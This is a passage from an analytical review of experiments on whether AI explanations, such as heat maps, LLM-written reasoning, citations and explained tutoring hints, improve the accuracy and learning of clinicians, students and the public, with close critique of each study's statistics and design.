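The results in the last four rows are all positive and more consistent than those in the first four, but each may reflect chance or practice effects. The most convincing gain in the table came from a heat map. The simple version of the theory is therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

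Heat maps may help more when seeing the location answers the question. Location doesn't tell a clinician the grade of a brain tumour, but finding a small lung lesion is most of the task. A second experiment by Senoner and colleagues fits this idea well. They asked 48 factory workers at Siemens to find defects in photographs of circuit boards, with a photograph of a faultless board for comparison. A worker who saw a highlighted spot could compare it with the same spot on the good board. Heat maps raised balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%, and workers with maps overruled 96.9% of the AI's errors, compared with 86.4% for those without.

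The radiologists' results fit this explanation less well. If the heat maps had let them check the AI's answers, they should have overruled more of its errors, as the factory workers did, but they overruled fewer. They also found no more lesions. A heat map can't help anyone check for a lesion the AI has missed, because it may not highlight the right place. It can help with a false alarm, because the radiologist can look at the suspicious spot and find nothing there. Senoner and colleagues do not report missed lesions and false alarms separately for the AI's wrong scores, and any comparison would be uncertain because there were so few wrong scores.

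Another explanation is that heat maps help when clinicians are rejecting a lot of good advice. Radiologists shown only a score rejected 27.6% of the AI's correct answers, so anything that made them follow it more often could have improved their accuracy considerably. The neurosurgeons, after seeing the AI's grade, disagreed with only 8.7% of its correct answers. This explanation accounts for the difference between the two experiments without assuming that anyone used a map to check the AI's advice. It also fits the fetal-age study, where changes in clinicians' accuracy often followed changes in their agreement with the AI. Solomon and colleagues' result fits less well, because their physicians still missed 36% of the cases the AI got right and the heat map barely helped. But the physicians could choose whether to open the map, and those who didn't could hardly have benefited from it.

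Expertise explains less of the variation in results. Annotations seemed to help non-radiologists more, and feature scores seemed to help junior clinicians more, but both comparisons are weak. Dermatologists' gains were unrelated to their years of experience. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with online workers who had no relevant experience, heat maps added 6.3 points, close to the 7.7 points they added for factory workers. Both groups may find a highlighted defect about equally easy to see. Expertise could matter more for melanoma, where recognising a named feature takes training.

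Showing the explanation last may have hidden a benefit in the neurosurgeon study. In the studies with a gap between sessions, it may have created an apparent benefit, because clinicians had already practised. Random assignment avoids both problems, but the experiments that used it still disagree. Heat maps helped radiologists identify healthy X-rays, had no measurable effect on Solomon and colleagues' physicians, and failed to protect hospital clinicians from a biased AI. Those three experiments also differ in the task, the accuracy of the AI and the clinicians' specialty. To test whether the content of the explanation matters, an experiment would have to give similar clinicians the same cases and advice, and vary only whether they see a location, a named feature or neither.

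## Clinicians given written explanations

A written explanation can include the AI's conclusion, which a heat map can't, and large language models now write explanations for any diagnosis, right or wrong. Most trials of these models compare doctors who have a chatbot with doctors who don't, so they can't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the AI's diagnosis. The experiments below come closer to doing so because they vary the explanation, or at least record how people responded to it.

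### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer and colleagues ran the radiology trial reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Its 20 cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge, a series of diagnostic puzzles. Each had a few lines of patient history and one or two CT or MRI scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis. One group worked unaided. The other three saw advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

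- The standard output gave one diagnosis, with either no reasons or a short rationale that mostly repeated the case description.
- The differential diagnosis listed five possible conditions from most to least likely, each with a brief justification.
- The step-by-step output, often called chain-of-thought, reasoned from the patient's symptoms and scans to one diagnosis.

| Comparison | Difference in accuracy (points) | 95% confidence interval |
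|---|---|---|
| Standard output vs no AI | +5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Differential diagnosis vs no AI | +2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step vs no AI | +12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |
| Step-by-step vs standard output | +7.2 | 0.3 to 14.2 |
| Step-by-step vs differential diagnosis | +9.7 | 3.2 to 16.3 |

The fourth row comes closest to showing an added effect of the explanation. A gain of 7.2 points is between one and two more correct diagnoses out of 20, which would matter a great deal if it also occurred in practice. But the interval almost reaches zero, and the two groups differed in more than the explanation.

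GPT-4 wrote each format from a separate prompt, and asking it to reason step by step changed some of its answers. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases with the step-by-step prompt and 75% with the standard one. This difference of one case in 20 is far too small to show that one prompt is better in general, but it meant that every radiologist in the step-by-step group received one more correct diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues kept the difference deliberately, to mimic the way hospitals would use such a model. The trial is therefore a fair comparison of the two prompts, but it cannot cleanly separate the effect of reading the reasons from the effect of more accurate advice.

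### How much of the gain came from better advice

Spitzer and colleagues also report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. The approximate rates below combine their separate figures for correct and incorrect explanations.

| | Standard output | Step-by-step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's diagnosis was right | 75% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was right | 89% | 92% |
| Radiologists followed it when it was wrong | 28% | 30% |

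Radiologists agreed with a correct diagnosis in about 67% of all cases with the standard output and 74% with the step-by-step output (the product of the first two rows). This 7-point gap is about the size of the whole gain. Part of it comes from GPT-4 being right more often, and the rest from radiologists accepting slightly more of its correct answers.

The better advice probably accounts for 3 to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Of the five extra correct diagnoses per hundred cases, radiologists would accept about 89%, and they would otherwise have got at most a quarter of those cases right. That limit follows from GPT-4 alone having done better than every group of radiologists in the trial. This leaves roughly 3 or 4 points for the explanation, too small an effect to distinguish from zero in a trial of this size.

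The third row shows that radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw the standard output. This is a problem for Spitzer and colleagues' main conclusion that the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. Support for that conclusion comes from the comparison with the differential diagnosis group, who followed a wrong first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five named conditions looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. They may be right, but the list changed the advice as well as the explanation. Its first suggestion was wrong in seven cases, compared with four for the step-by-step output, and some of the extra errors may have been unusually believable.

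Several further analyses try to make the comparison fairer:

- A regression that held constant whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct still favoured the step-by-step group over the standard group, with odds of a correct answer about 1.7 times as high (p = 0.016).
- After adjustment for the radiologists' experience, IT skills and similar characteristics, the advantage over the standard output was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.081). The paper prints an identical estimate, interval and p-value for the comparison between the standard output and no AI, so one of the two may be a copying error.
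- Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the advice and answers cut the advantage to 2.5 points. This isn't a better estimate, since reasoning takes up space and time to read, and the adjustment removes part of what the trial was testing.

The most direct check used only cases where the diagnosis and the explanation were equally correct in all three formats. Accuracy on these was 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with the standard output, 94.0% with the step-by-step output and 95.8% with the differential diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and the differential diagnosis, which had done worst of the three overall, did slightly better than the other two.

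Spitzer and colleagues reply that this check excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference. That is true, and the standard group was already at 90%, which left little room to improve. The percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases. GPT-4 was almost certainly right on all of them, since accuracy would otherwise have been very unlikely to reach 95.8%, so the check provides no evidence about catching errors. Its 4.4-point difference between the step-by-step and standard formats is close to the 3 or 4 points left over above, and just as uncertain.

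However, the comparison may understate the benefit of adding reasons to a diagnosis given without any, because some standard outputs included a short rationale. The trial gives good evidence that radiologists did better with the step-by-step output than without AI. It gives weak evidence that the reasoning itself contributed, and almost none that the reasoning helped anyone catch a mistake.

### Text and heat maps for chest X-rays

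In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) avoided unequal advice by using the same image classifier in every condition. They recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had trained in reading chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant judged whether it was absent, maybe present or definitely present. Everyone judged 20 X-rays in each of four conditions: the suggestion alone, with a heat map, with a written explanation, or with both. The order of the conditions was random, and participants believed each one used a different AI.

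A second part of the model generated the explanations. It was trained on sentences from radiology reports, so it described evidence much as a radiologist would, giving its location, size and degree of certainty.

The AI was right 70% of the time. Three radiologists also scored every explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained, whether or not the AI's suggestion was right. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median score and named the four combinations:

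| | AI wrong | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Revealing | Confusing |
| Explanation mostly correct | Misleading | Convincing |

Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four conditions overall, but differences appeared when the team separated right suggestions from wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people with text alone were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heat maps alone and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. When the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people with text alone were 6.6 points more accurate than people with heat maps alone and 5.7 points more accurate than people with both. Both results are consistent with people agreeing with the AI more often when they had text alone. They agreed 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

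Most of these comparisons are between different kinds of explanation. The clearest comparison with the AI's suggestion alone involves misleading explanations. When the AI was wrong but its explanation was mostly correct, people agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than they did without an explanation.

Text and heat maps worked best together. When correct advice came with a good explanation (convincing) or wrong advice came with a poor one (revealing), people who saw both text and map were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw only the suggestion. Text alone brought no such gain. Perhaps clinicians used the map to check the text, since a sentence about the left lung is easy to doubt if the colour is over the right. A hospital couldn't show only the helpful explanations, though, because identifying them requires knowing whether the AI is right, and anyone who knew that wouldn't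 need the explanation.

The team chose X-rays to cover the full range of explanation scores but did not randomly assign good and bad explanations to the same X-ray. When a wrong diagnosis has a mostly correct explanation, the X-ray is probably one where that diagnosis looks reasonable. The statistical model allows for some X-rays being harder than others, which partly addresses this. Several of the differences also have p-values just below 0.05.

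On average, participants ranked text alone first, although it helped them least when the AI was wrong. They ranked heat maps last, below no explanation. They also estimated that the AI was 17% less accurate with heat maps than with text, but its accuracy was the same.

### Why a correct explanation of a wrong answer does harm

Suppose a patient has pneumonia, but the AI suggests bleeding into the lungs and its explanation cites hazy patches in both lungs. The doctor finds the patches exactly where the explanation describes them and feels more confident in the AI. But pneumonia can cause hazy patches too, so finding them does little to distinguish the two diagnoses.

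If 80% of patients with bleeding and 80% of patients with pneumonia have such patches, seeing them doesn't change the odds between the two. To change the odds, the explanation would have to mention something more common in one condition than the other, such as coughing up blood. A true but uninformative description does harm because the doctor checks it, inevitably finds it accurate, and feels that she has tested the diagnosis too.

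A clinician is less likely to be misled by wrong advice when the explanation is also full of mistakes. In one of Kayser and colleagues' examples, the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and supported it with explanations that the radiologists had rated poorly. Clinicians who saw these explanations were more accurate, presumably because they looked for the evidence and couldn't find it.

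If developers make a system's descriptions more accurate without improving its diagnoses, doctors will therefore accept more of its correct answers and more of its errors. A written explanation would be safer if it had to include the main alternative diagnosis and evidence against it, but none of the experiments in this section tested that format. The differential diagnoses in the radiology trial came closest, but they included arguments for each condition, not against the alternatives.

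### Skin disease: the public and primary care physicians

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared written explanations with other kinds in two experiments. In the first, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. In the second, 153 primary care physicians entered up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of skin diseases. The team randomly assigned each person to see the AI's prediction and confidence either alone or with a heat map, similar images, or text from GPT-4V, a language model that can read images.

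The team's own model made the diagnoses, and the team then prompted GPT-4V to explain them. Every group therefore received the same advice, unlike in the radiology trial. It also means that the explanations were written to justify another model's conclusions and don't show how that model reached them. When the diagnosing model misclassified an unusual mole as melanoma, GPT-4V's explanation listed signs of melanoma, including that "the shape of one half does not match the other half".

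For the public, text raised accuracy the most, and it also did the most damage when the AI was wrong.

| Change in the public's accuracy (points) | Prediction alone | Prediction and text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | +8.6 | +13.4 | +4.8 |
| AI wrong | −14.6 | −21.1 | −6.5 |
| All cases | +4.8 | +7.7 | +2.9 |

Xu and colleagues call the text a double-edged sword, since it raised the public's scores when the AI was right and lowered them when it was wrong. The AI was right on ten of every 12 photographs, so the gains outweighed the losses, but the overall gain of 2.9 points was not statistically significant. The extra harm from wrong advice was only just significant (p = 0.035). By the break-even calculation used earlier for choosing test cases, text would help the public with any AI that is right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 / 11.3), if people responded to a less accurate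 AI in the same way.

The quality of the written explanations mattered little. Dermatologists rated each one, and when the AI was right but the explanation was poor, people given text gained 11.7 points more than people given heat maps. Zewe's MIT article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. This may be because a vague description, such as "an irregular border", can seem to fit most moles.

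Physicians, by contrast, seemed to do worse when text accompanied the prediction. The prediction alone raised the share of cases in which their first diagnosis was correct by 25.8 points, while the prediction with text raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of the four groups. Zewe reports that clinicians performed best with no explanation. This is true of the averages, but the 8.1-point shortfall has a 95% confidence interval from −20.7 to +4.4 (p = 0.268). With fewer than 40 physicians for each kind of explanation, the experiment can't establish whether text hurt them, had no effect or helped a little.

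Xu and colleagues also conclude that physicians resisted the AI's errors, because wrong predictions barely changed their accuracy. This is weak evidence, since the physicians' first diagnosis was correct in only 11.5% of cases without AI, and their accuracy could not fall much further. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would be no less accurate. The public's accuracy started at 69.7%, on an easier question with two possible answers, so it could fall much more.

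To compare people on the same task, the team gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students and found more "deferential" participants among them, meaning people who were right only when the AI was. Someone who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the difficult cases would also meet that definition, so the comparison partly measures skill.

Wrong advice can lead clinicians to make many errors on cases they would otherwise get right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment did not vary explanations, but it suggests that medical training alone does not keep people from following bad advice.

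Xu and colleagues also had half the participants answer before seeing the AI's output, while the other half saw it immediately. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups. But among physicians given written explanations, seeing the AI's output first raised the share of deferential participants by 19 percentage points, more than with any other kind of explanation. This result is tentative because it comes from splitting an already small group in two.

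### Citations as reasons

A language model can also support its answer by citing published sources. Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology (*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 2026). Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could revise their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. No group saw the AI's answers without the sources, so the gain can't be attributed to the sources alone.

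The more interesting figures concern what physicians did when they and the AI disagreed.

| | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Relying on a source's apparent support was sensible, because the AI was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters found a supporting source and 65.8% of the others. But when a source seemed to support a wrong AI answer, physicians gave up a correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. The misleading X-ray explanations showed the same pattern, in which the reason given can pass a check even though the answer is wrong.

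These figures don't show that the sources caused the physicians to change their minds. The physicians themselves judged how well the sources supported the AI's answer, and someone already persuaded by the answer may rate that support more highly.

An older experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues is consistent with these findings. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that written explanations from a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained non-trivial errors.

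### Reconciling the radiology and skin-disease results

Written reasons appeared to raise radiologists' performance by 7.2 points and lower primary care physicians' by 8.1, but much of this difference may be due to chance. If about 3.5 points of the radiologists' gain remain after removing the effect of better advice, the two effects differ by roughly 12 points, with a standard error of about 7 calculated from the published intervals. If the true effects were equal, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in nine.

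If the conflict is real, expertise is the most obvious possible cause, and Zewe quotes Xu in support of this idea. A clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion. This would explain why text influenced the public more than it influenced physicians. It doesn't explain the results for radiologists, who were reading scans in their own specialty and should have needed the text least.

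The reader's ability to check the claims in the text may matter more. A radiologist can compare each step of the reasoning with the scan and the patient's history. The primary care physicians had a single photograph and no history, and they rarely identified the diseases unaided. For them, a paragraph about the colour and shape of a rash may have added to the uncertainty. But if checking explained the radiologists' gain, they should have rejected more wrong diagnoses when they saw the reasoning, and they didn't.

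The explanations were also produced differently. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 generated its reasoning while reaching a diagnosis, so a weak diagnosis could in principle have come with visibly weak reasoning. GPT-4V instead generated a justification for whatever answer it was given. That should make its text worse at exposing errors, but it would not explain why physicians did worse when the AI was right. Nearly all of the shortfall must come from those cases, because wrong predictions hardly changed physicians' accuracy.

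The simplest account is that written explanations usually make people follow the AI a little more, and that whether this helps depends on how accurate the AI is. The radiologists and the public both accepted more advice when it came with an explanation, and both performed better, with AIs that were right about 80% of the time. In the chest X-ray experiment, where the AI was right 70% of the time, people also agreed with it more but performed no better overall.

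The primary care physicians are the exception. The AI was right on about 79% of their cases, but after they saw its answer, their first diagnosis was correct only about a third of the time. Even counting all three of their diagnoses, they were correct on only about 60% of cases. They often rejected good advice, so they had more to gain from persuasion than anyone else in these experiments, but text explanations seem, if anything, to have persuaded them less. Perhaps a clumsy description gave them something to disagree with and led them to reject a correct diagnosis. Xu and colleagues' data don't support this either, because text that dermatologists had rated highly did no better among the physicians.

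## Students told why a tutoring system gave a hint or chose a task

A student can follow a correct hint without learning anything, so experiments on tutoring systems usually test students before and after they use the system. The effect of adding an explanation is the difference in learning gain between students who got hints with explanations and students who got the same hints without them.

### How a tutor chooses a hint

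The tutor in *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2021) teaches university students to solve constraint satisfaction problems, which involve finding values that obey several rules at once, such as meeting times that never require anyone to be in two places. The students learn AC-3, a procedure that repeatedly crosses out values that break a rule. They practise on a diagram, where they can check one rule at a time, let the software run the whole procedure, or reset everything.

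The tutor bases its hints on how a student uses these tools:

1. The researchers recorded how 110 earlier students had used the software and tested how much each had learned.
2. An algorithm sorted those students into two groups that behaved differently, one of which had learned more.
3. A second algorithm found rules that told the groups apart and gave each rule a weight. Frequent resetting, for example, was typical of the lower-learning group.
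4. After every action by a new student, the tutor checks which rules her behaviour matches. Her score for each group is the weight of the rules she matches divided by the weight of all that group's rules.
5. If she looks more like the lower-learning group, the tutor ranks the possible hints by the weights of the rules behind them and shows her the top one.

In one example, a student matched lower-learning rules with a total weight of 432 out of 1,383, which gave her a lower-learning score of 0.31. She matched none of the higher-learning rules, so her higher-learning score was 0. Three hints applied to her: reset less often (ranked at 98), run the procedure automatically less often (87), and pause longer after single steps (18). The tutor gave her the first hint, telling her that she was using the reset button too much.

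A full explanation of that hint would be the five steps with her own numbers filled in. Conati and colleagues spread most of this over six pages, three giving reasons and three showing calculations. Students could open them by clicking "Why am I delivered this hint?" One of the calculation pages listed all the hints that applied, so a student who opened it got two extra pieces of advice as well as an explanation.

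### More trust, but no clear gain in learning

An earlier trial with two groups of 19 had shown that students learned more with the hints than without them. To find out what explanations add, Conati and colleagues recruited 72 students and gave some of them the explanation button. They excluded 25 students who never received a hint because the tutor classified them as learning well, which left 30 with the button and 17 without. The exclusion is fair because an explanation that comes with a hint can't affect whether the first hint appears.

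Of those 30, 24 opened at least one explanation, and the main analysis compared these 24 with the 17. Students with explanations gained 0.49 of the marks they could still have gained after the first test, and students without them gained 0.45 (p = 0.7). This is a standardised difference of 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.7, so the experiment could have missed a substantial benefit or harm. The explanations also had little time to work. Students received only two or three hints each in a session of at least two and a half hours, and looked at the explanations for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint.

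Ratings of the hints improved more clearly. Students who had opened explanations were more likely to trust the tutor to give appropriate hints (p = 0.009), to find the hints helpful (p = 0.002) and to want them again (p = 0.004). They were not significantly more likely to say they understood why they had received the hints, even though the explanations were about this.

Some of the improvement in ratings may come from leaving out the six students who never opened an explanation. One of them had not found the hint useful and expected the explanation to be no better, and another didn't need the hint to finish the task. The group without the button probably contained similar students, whose ratings still counted.

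Conati and colleagues also tested whether the effect of explanations on learning depended on any of 11 traits and abilities. It did for conscientiousness, the tendency to be organised and diligent (p = 0.035). Less conscientious students tended to learn more with explanations than without them, and more conscientious students tended to learn less. The team suggests that diligent students follow hints without being told why, while others need a reason. But 11 independent tests have a 43% chance of producing at least one result with p < 0.05 even if explanations affect nobody.

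Students low in a second trait, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), spent less time looking at the explanations (p = 0.008). Together, the two results suggested that some of the students who would benefit most from explanations were the least likely to read them.

### Showing the explanation automatically

*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (Bahel, Sriram and Conati, 2024) tested explanations adapted to those students, recruiting only people who scored low on both traits. One group used the original tutor, in which explanations were optional. For the other group, the first page of the explanation opened automatically beside each hint, and if students tried to close it within 27 seconds, a message encouraged them to keep reading.

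| | Optional explanations | Automatic explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Students who received hints | 16 | 20 |
| Went beyond the first page | 3 | 14 |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain (1 = all available marks) | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Students in the second group were also more likely to say they understood why the tutor gave hints (p = 0.04). Seven of the ten students who saw the message to keep reading closed the explanation anyway, so opening the page automatically seems to explain most of the difference in reading.

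The learning result is hard to take at face value. The standardised difference is 2.88, which would put almost every student in the automatic group above the average of the other group. On the scale that Bahel and colleagues use, 1.2 is already very large. Yet both groups had the same textbook chapter, practice problems and type of hint, and the explanations took only about half a minute per hint. The experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on this result.

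Bahel and colleagues also made the hint's text larger and changed its colour for the automatic group, because students in a pilot had looked at the explanation before the hint and become confused. Some students in the automatic group may have learned more because they noticed the hints. The design also can't show that adapting explanations to personality helps, because it didn't test automatic explanations on students with high scores, who might benefit just as much.

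### A tutor that chooses the next activity

Other tutoring systems choose what kind of activity a student does next. Pyrenees, a web-based probability tutor, can have a student solve a problem alone, solve it with the tutor or study a worked solution. In *The Impact of Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning on Student Performance* (2023), Sanz Ausin, Maniktala and colleagues used reinforcement learning to make this choice. The software used records of earlier students to search for a policy, or way of choosing activities, that would lead to the largest learning gains.

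In autumn 2018, students taught with this policy did not learn detectably more than students taught with a policy written by experts. The following spring, the team added short messages to the learned policy, such as one saying that "the AI agent" thought the student should view a worked example to learn how some new rules worked. Students with the learned policy then did significantly better than those with the expert policy. A third group chose their own activities and did about as well as the expert-policy group.

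In an earlier paper on the same work, Sanz Ausin and colleagues (2020) conclude that the learned policy could beat the expert policy "only if simple explanations are present". But no group in the spring term had the learned policy without explanations, so the conclusion depends on comparing students across the two terms.

A significant lead in spring and a non-significant one in autumn don't show that the lead grew. Suppose, with invented figures, that the learned policy led by 3 points in autumn and 9 in spring, each with a standard error of 4. Only the spring lead is significant, but the 6-point difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.3).

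Even a clear difference between terms wouldn't show that the explanations helped. Comparison with the expert-policy group accounts for anything that changed everyone's scores in the spring, such as a better lecturer, but not for changes that favour one policy, such as an intake of weaker students who benefit more from worked examples. Also, only students with the learned policy received messages, and a friendly sentence before each activity might have helped the expert-policy group just as much. To isolate the effect of the explanations, the team needed to run the learned policy with and without messages in the same term.

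### Suggestions with and without reasons

*XAI to Increase the Effectiveness of an Intelligent Pedagogical Agent* (Hostetter, Conati and colleagues, 2023) reports a later experiment with Pyrenees that included the missing group. Students in all three groups chose their own activities, and in two of the groups the tutor sometimes suggested a different one. One of those two groups also saw a sentence explaining each suggestion. The wording depended on whether a classifier had predicted, from the student's behaviour so far, that she wanted to learn as much as possible or to finish efficiently. A student in the first category might read that solving a problem alone would "reinforce your knowledge", and a student in the second that she would "learn more efficiently".

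| | Students | Test before | Matching test after | Gain in points | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions with explanations | 39 | 73.1% | 81.4% | 8.3 | 0.136 |
| Suggestions only | 56 | 76.7% | 79.2% | 2.5 | −0.065 |
| No suggestions | 49 | 75.3% | 76.3% | 1.0 | −0.024 |

The explanations added 5.8 points to the average gain. The significance test used the last column, where the explanation group beat both the suggestions-only group (p = 0.031) and the group with no suggestions (p = 0.023). When the final test included six harder problems, the explanation group still beat the suggestions-only group (p = 0.039). That group didn't spend significantly longer on the practice problems.

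The normalised gain divides a student's improvement by the square root of the share of marks missed on the first test. This gives extra weight to students who started near the top. A student who falls from 96% to 86% scores −0.5, while one who falls from 64% to 54% scores only −0.17. The suggestions-only group could therefore improve by 2.5 points on average and still have a negative normalised gain. The statistical test compared ranks, which limits the influence of a few extreme scores, but small slips by strong students may still have made this group look worse than it was. The two groups were only 2.2 points apart on the final matching test.

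Even so, this is better evidence than the comparison between terms, and the best in this section that explaining a tutor's choices can improve learning. It doesn't show that the personal wording mattered, because no group saw a generic explanation. It is also unclear how the explanations worked. Suggestions without explanations had no detectable benefit over no suggestions, perhaps because students ignored them. If so, the explanations may have helped by persuading students to accept good suggestions. Or reminding students why practice is useful may have made them work harder, whatever they chose.

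Hostetter and colleagues also tested five personality traits. Conscientiousness, which had seemed to matter with the constraint-satisfaction tutor, made no significant difference to the overall learning gain. Extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism did, with p-values between 0.040 and 0.048. Different traits appeared to matter in the two experiments, so there is little basis yet for using a personality test to decide who should get an explanation.

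### Explained hints for beginner programmers

iSnap is a programming environment in which beginners build programs by snapping blocks together. It compares a student's unfinished program with stored correct solutions, finds the closest one and suggests a block that would bring the program nearer to it. Marwan, Lytle and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Adding Textual Explanations to Next-step Hints*, added a sentence to each suggestion saying where to find the block, what it does and why the program needs it. For the "pen down" block, the sentence explained that the block makes a character leave a trail as it moves, which has to happen before it can draw a polygon. This justifies the hint, but it also teaches some programming, and it gives no information about how iSnap found the hint.

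The team tested the sentences on 88 crowd workers who had never programmed. Everyone received a hint every two minutes during the first task, with or without the added sentences.

| | Hints with text (48 people) | Hints only (40 people) | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average usefulness rating | 8.28 | 7.36 | 0.021 |
| Hints followed | 75% | 62% | 0.137 |
| Parts of first task completed (out of 4) | 2.31 | 2.15 | 0.665 |
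| Parts of second task completed (out of 4) | 2.15 | 2.48 | 0.288 |

People liked the explained hints better, but there is no sign that the explanations helped them program better. The 95% confidence interval for the first task runs from about 0.4 fewer parts to 0.8 more, so a useful benefit remains possible. Everyone received randomly chosen types of help during the second task, so it didn't test unaided learning.

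About half of these people also had to explain each hint in their own words. Those who had seen the added text related the hint to their own program in 52% of their answers, compared with 22% for the others. The first group could still see the text while they wrote, so they may have been paraphrasing it.

In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Automated Programming Hints*, Marwan, Williams and Price (2019) studied self-explanation prompts, which ask the student for a reason instead of giving one, for example "Why do you think the system recommended this hint?" They randomly assigned 201 crowd workers to three groups and offered no hints on the second task.

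| | No hints (63 people) | Hints with text (79 people) | Hints with text and prompts (59 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of first task completed (out of 4) | 2.00 | 2.53 | 2.80 |
| Parts of second task completed (out of 4) | 2.09 | 1.90 | 2.47 |
| Completed both parts of the second task that repeated the first | 41.2% | 49.3% | 67.7% |

Hints with text helped people on the first task, when the hints were available (p = 0.045 compared with no hints). After the hints were removed, people who had used them did no better than people who had never had hints.

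The prompts may have made the benefit last. On the two parts of the second task that repeated the first task, the group with prompts did better than the group with text alone (p = 0.028), but the team chose that comparison after finding no significant difference among the three groups on the second task as a whole (p = 0.06). People who had to explain each hint kept it open longer, typically 27 seconds rather than 16, and asked for fewer hints. The experiment doesn't measure what the text adds to a hint, because every hint came with text.

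Marwan and Price's *iSnap* tested hints with both text and prompts in a university course for four weeks. Among 62 students, those offered the hints scored 7.8 points higher on in-class programming exercises than those with no hints (p = 0.043). On a later multiple-choice test without hints, they averaged 86.7%, against 87.8% for the others. The trial compared the complete hints with no hints, so it can't show whether the explanations caused either result. When asked which version of the hints was most useful, about half the students chose hints with text and only a handful chose any version with prompts, although there is better evidence that the prompts help people later.

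### Explained feedback on comments about videos

AVW-Space, a platform for learning from videos, asks students to write comments as they watch. A classifier grades each comment from 1 (off topic or merely agreeing) to 5 (the student plans how to improve). In *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explanations in Active Video Watching*, Lumapas, Mitrovic and colleagues (2025) added explanations of these grades. Explanations of low grades came with a suggestion and an example of a better comment, so they also taught students how to write one.

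The team compared 44 software engineering students in New Zealand, who could open explanations, with 54 in the Philippines, who saw only the grades. The two groups wrote about the same number of comments, but the New Zealand students averaged 10.4 comments graded 3 or higher, compared with 5.8 for the Philippine students. The New Zealand students' scores on a one-minute test of concepts related to empathy, the subject of the videos, rose from 7.8 to 11.3, while the Philippine students' scores hardly changed (9.1 to 9.2).

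The researchers did not assign these students at random, and the two groups differed in country, university and teachers. The analysis included only students who completed both surveys, and 83% of the New Zealand students completed the second, compared with 50% of the Philippine students.

Another reason for doubt is that the New Zealand students averaged fewer than 0.5 low-graded comments each, so at least half of them had none. Unless they deleted or rewrote poor comments, those students never saw the suggestions and examples meant to help them improve. They may have written better comments from the start. The grades are also a questionable measure of success, because a student who has read what the classifier rewards can earn a higher grade without thinking harder about the video.

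### Offering an explanation is not the same as having it read

Students often leave explanations unopened. Of the 16 students given optional explanations by Bahel and colleagues, nine never looked at one. Four saw no need, three hadn't noticed the button and two didn't want the distraction. In programming classes, the explanations came with hints, which many students didn't open. In a classroom study by Marwan and colleagues, 15 to 21 of the 45 students asked for hints on each exercise, and in the four-week trial, between 42% and 52% of students opened a hint on each task.

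An experiment can therefore measure two effects. The effect of offering explanations is the difference in results between all students who could open them, including those who never opened one, and students who couldn't. A school needs this figure to decide whether to switch the feature on. The effect of reading an explanation is the difference it makes for a student who looks at it, which matters more to someone trying to write better explanations.

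Suppose 40% of students would open explanations if they could. These keener students would average 75 on the final test without explanations, and the rest would average 65. Suppose also that reading explanations adds 5 points.

| | Would open explanations (40%) | Would not (60%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not offered | 75 | 65 | 69 |
| Offered | 80 | 65 | 71 |

Offering explanations adds 2 points. Within the group offered them, readers score 15 points higher than non-readers, three times the true effect of reading, because readers were already 10 points ahead. Comparing readers with everyone in the group not offered explanations, as Conati and colleagues did, gives a difference of 11 points. With random assignment, researchers can estimate the true effect of reading by dividing the effect of offering by the share of students who opened an explanation (2 / 0.4 = 5). This works only if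 the offer doesn't affect students who never open one.

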